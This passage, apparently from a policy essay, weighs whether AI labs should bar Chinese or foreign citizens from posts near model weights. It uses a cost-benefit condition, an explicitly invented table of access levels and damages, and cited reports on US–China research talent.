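A lab wants only a few hires, so its loss depends on how far down the ranking of candidates it has to go, not on the total number of people excluded. If ability has nothing to do with citizenship, the best candidate in the first group has an 18 percent chance of being excluded by a bar on Chinese citizens and a 50 percent chance of being excluded by a citizens-only rule. To hire the ten best eligible people, a lab would on average have to go down to the 12th-best candidate overall under the bar and the 20th under the citizens-only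 rule. In the group with the larger share of foreign citizens, it would have to go down to about the 14th or 15th under the bar and the 28th under the citizens-only rule.

Excluding candidates is a much greater loss in a narrow specialty than in general engineering, where the 20th-best of 1,000 people may be nearly as good as the tenth. If only five people in the country can both judge a nerve-agent recipe and run a large model evaluation, a rule that excludes two of them may leave the job unfilled.

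### When a bar is worth its cost

A bar on hiring someone pays only if

*p* × *D* > *V*

Here *p* is the chance that the person is compromised (working for a foreign government or likely to give in to one), *D* is the damage their access would let them do, and *V* is how much more they are worth to the employer than the next-best candidate. Strictly, *p* should be this person's risk minus the replacement's, because the replacement could also be compromised.

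Suppose *V* is $1 million over the time the person stays and *p* is one in 1,000. The bar is then worthwhile only if the person could do more than $1 billion of damage. The table applies this calculation to four jobs, and all the figures are invented.

| Access | Possible damage | Expected loss | Cost of controls | Net value of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers only | $1 million | $1,000 | None | About $1 million |
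| Logged queries to an unreleased model | $100 million | $100,000 | None | $900,000 |
| Can copy model weights alone | $10 billion | $10 million | None | −$9 million |
| Can run approved code on weights but not copy them | $500 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

With these numbers, the lab should hire this person but not let them copy the weights. Isolating the weights reduces the possible damage by 95 percent, which makes the hire worthwhile even after subtracting $300,000 for slower research. That figure is arguably too high, because a sensible lab would impose the same controls on American staff and so pay for most of them whether or not it hired a foreigner.

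The result depends heavily on *p*. At one in 10,000, even unrestricted access to the weights comes out neutral. At one in 100, logged queries only break even, and giving a researcher access to isolated weights is a clear loss. People who disagree about a bar may therefore differ only in their estimates of *p*, which neither side can measure.

Nobody knows *p*. We can't estimate it from the few public cases, because they leave out undetected spies and labs don't publish how many employees they have from each country. If a lab barred Chinese citizens, a foreign intelligence service would also try harder to place or recruit Americans there, so the replacement would pose a greater risk and the bar would achieve less.

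The damage from a theft is almost as uncertain. A stolen model loses value as rivals catch up, but in the meantime the thief could remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. The company bears only part of that harm, so it could reach the opposite conclusion from the government about the same employee.

People who favor a bar may underestimate *V* for safety staff by counting only an excluded researcher's productivity, while multiplying the chance of a theft by billions of dollars. If stolen weights could cause a catastrophe, so could a flaw that the excluded researcher would have found and the next-best candidate would miss. A small difference in the chance of finding that flaw could therefore be worth as much as a small difference in the chance of a theft.

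The condition also leaves out the effect on everyone else. Barring people from one job may lead colleagues of the same nationality to leave, or students to go elsewhere. The spread of fear beyond the investigated universities suggests this. Sheehan thinks the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the espionage risk, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (March 2026) argues that restrictions may weaken American research more than they harm China. Both judgments concern the country as a whole and are compatible with barring someone from a few posts close to the model weights.

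*US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that a Hoover Institution and Stanford study found China now produces researchers for its most advanced models who never trained or worked abroad. If so, each researcher an American lab turns away may add less to China's capabilities than before, though the lab would still lose that person's contribution.
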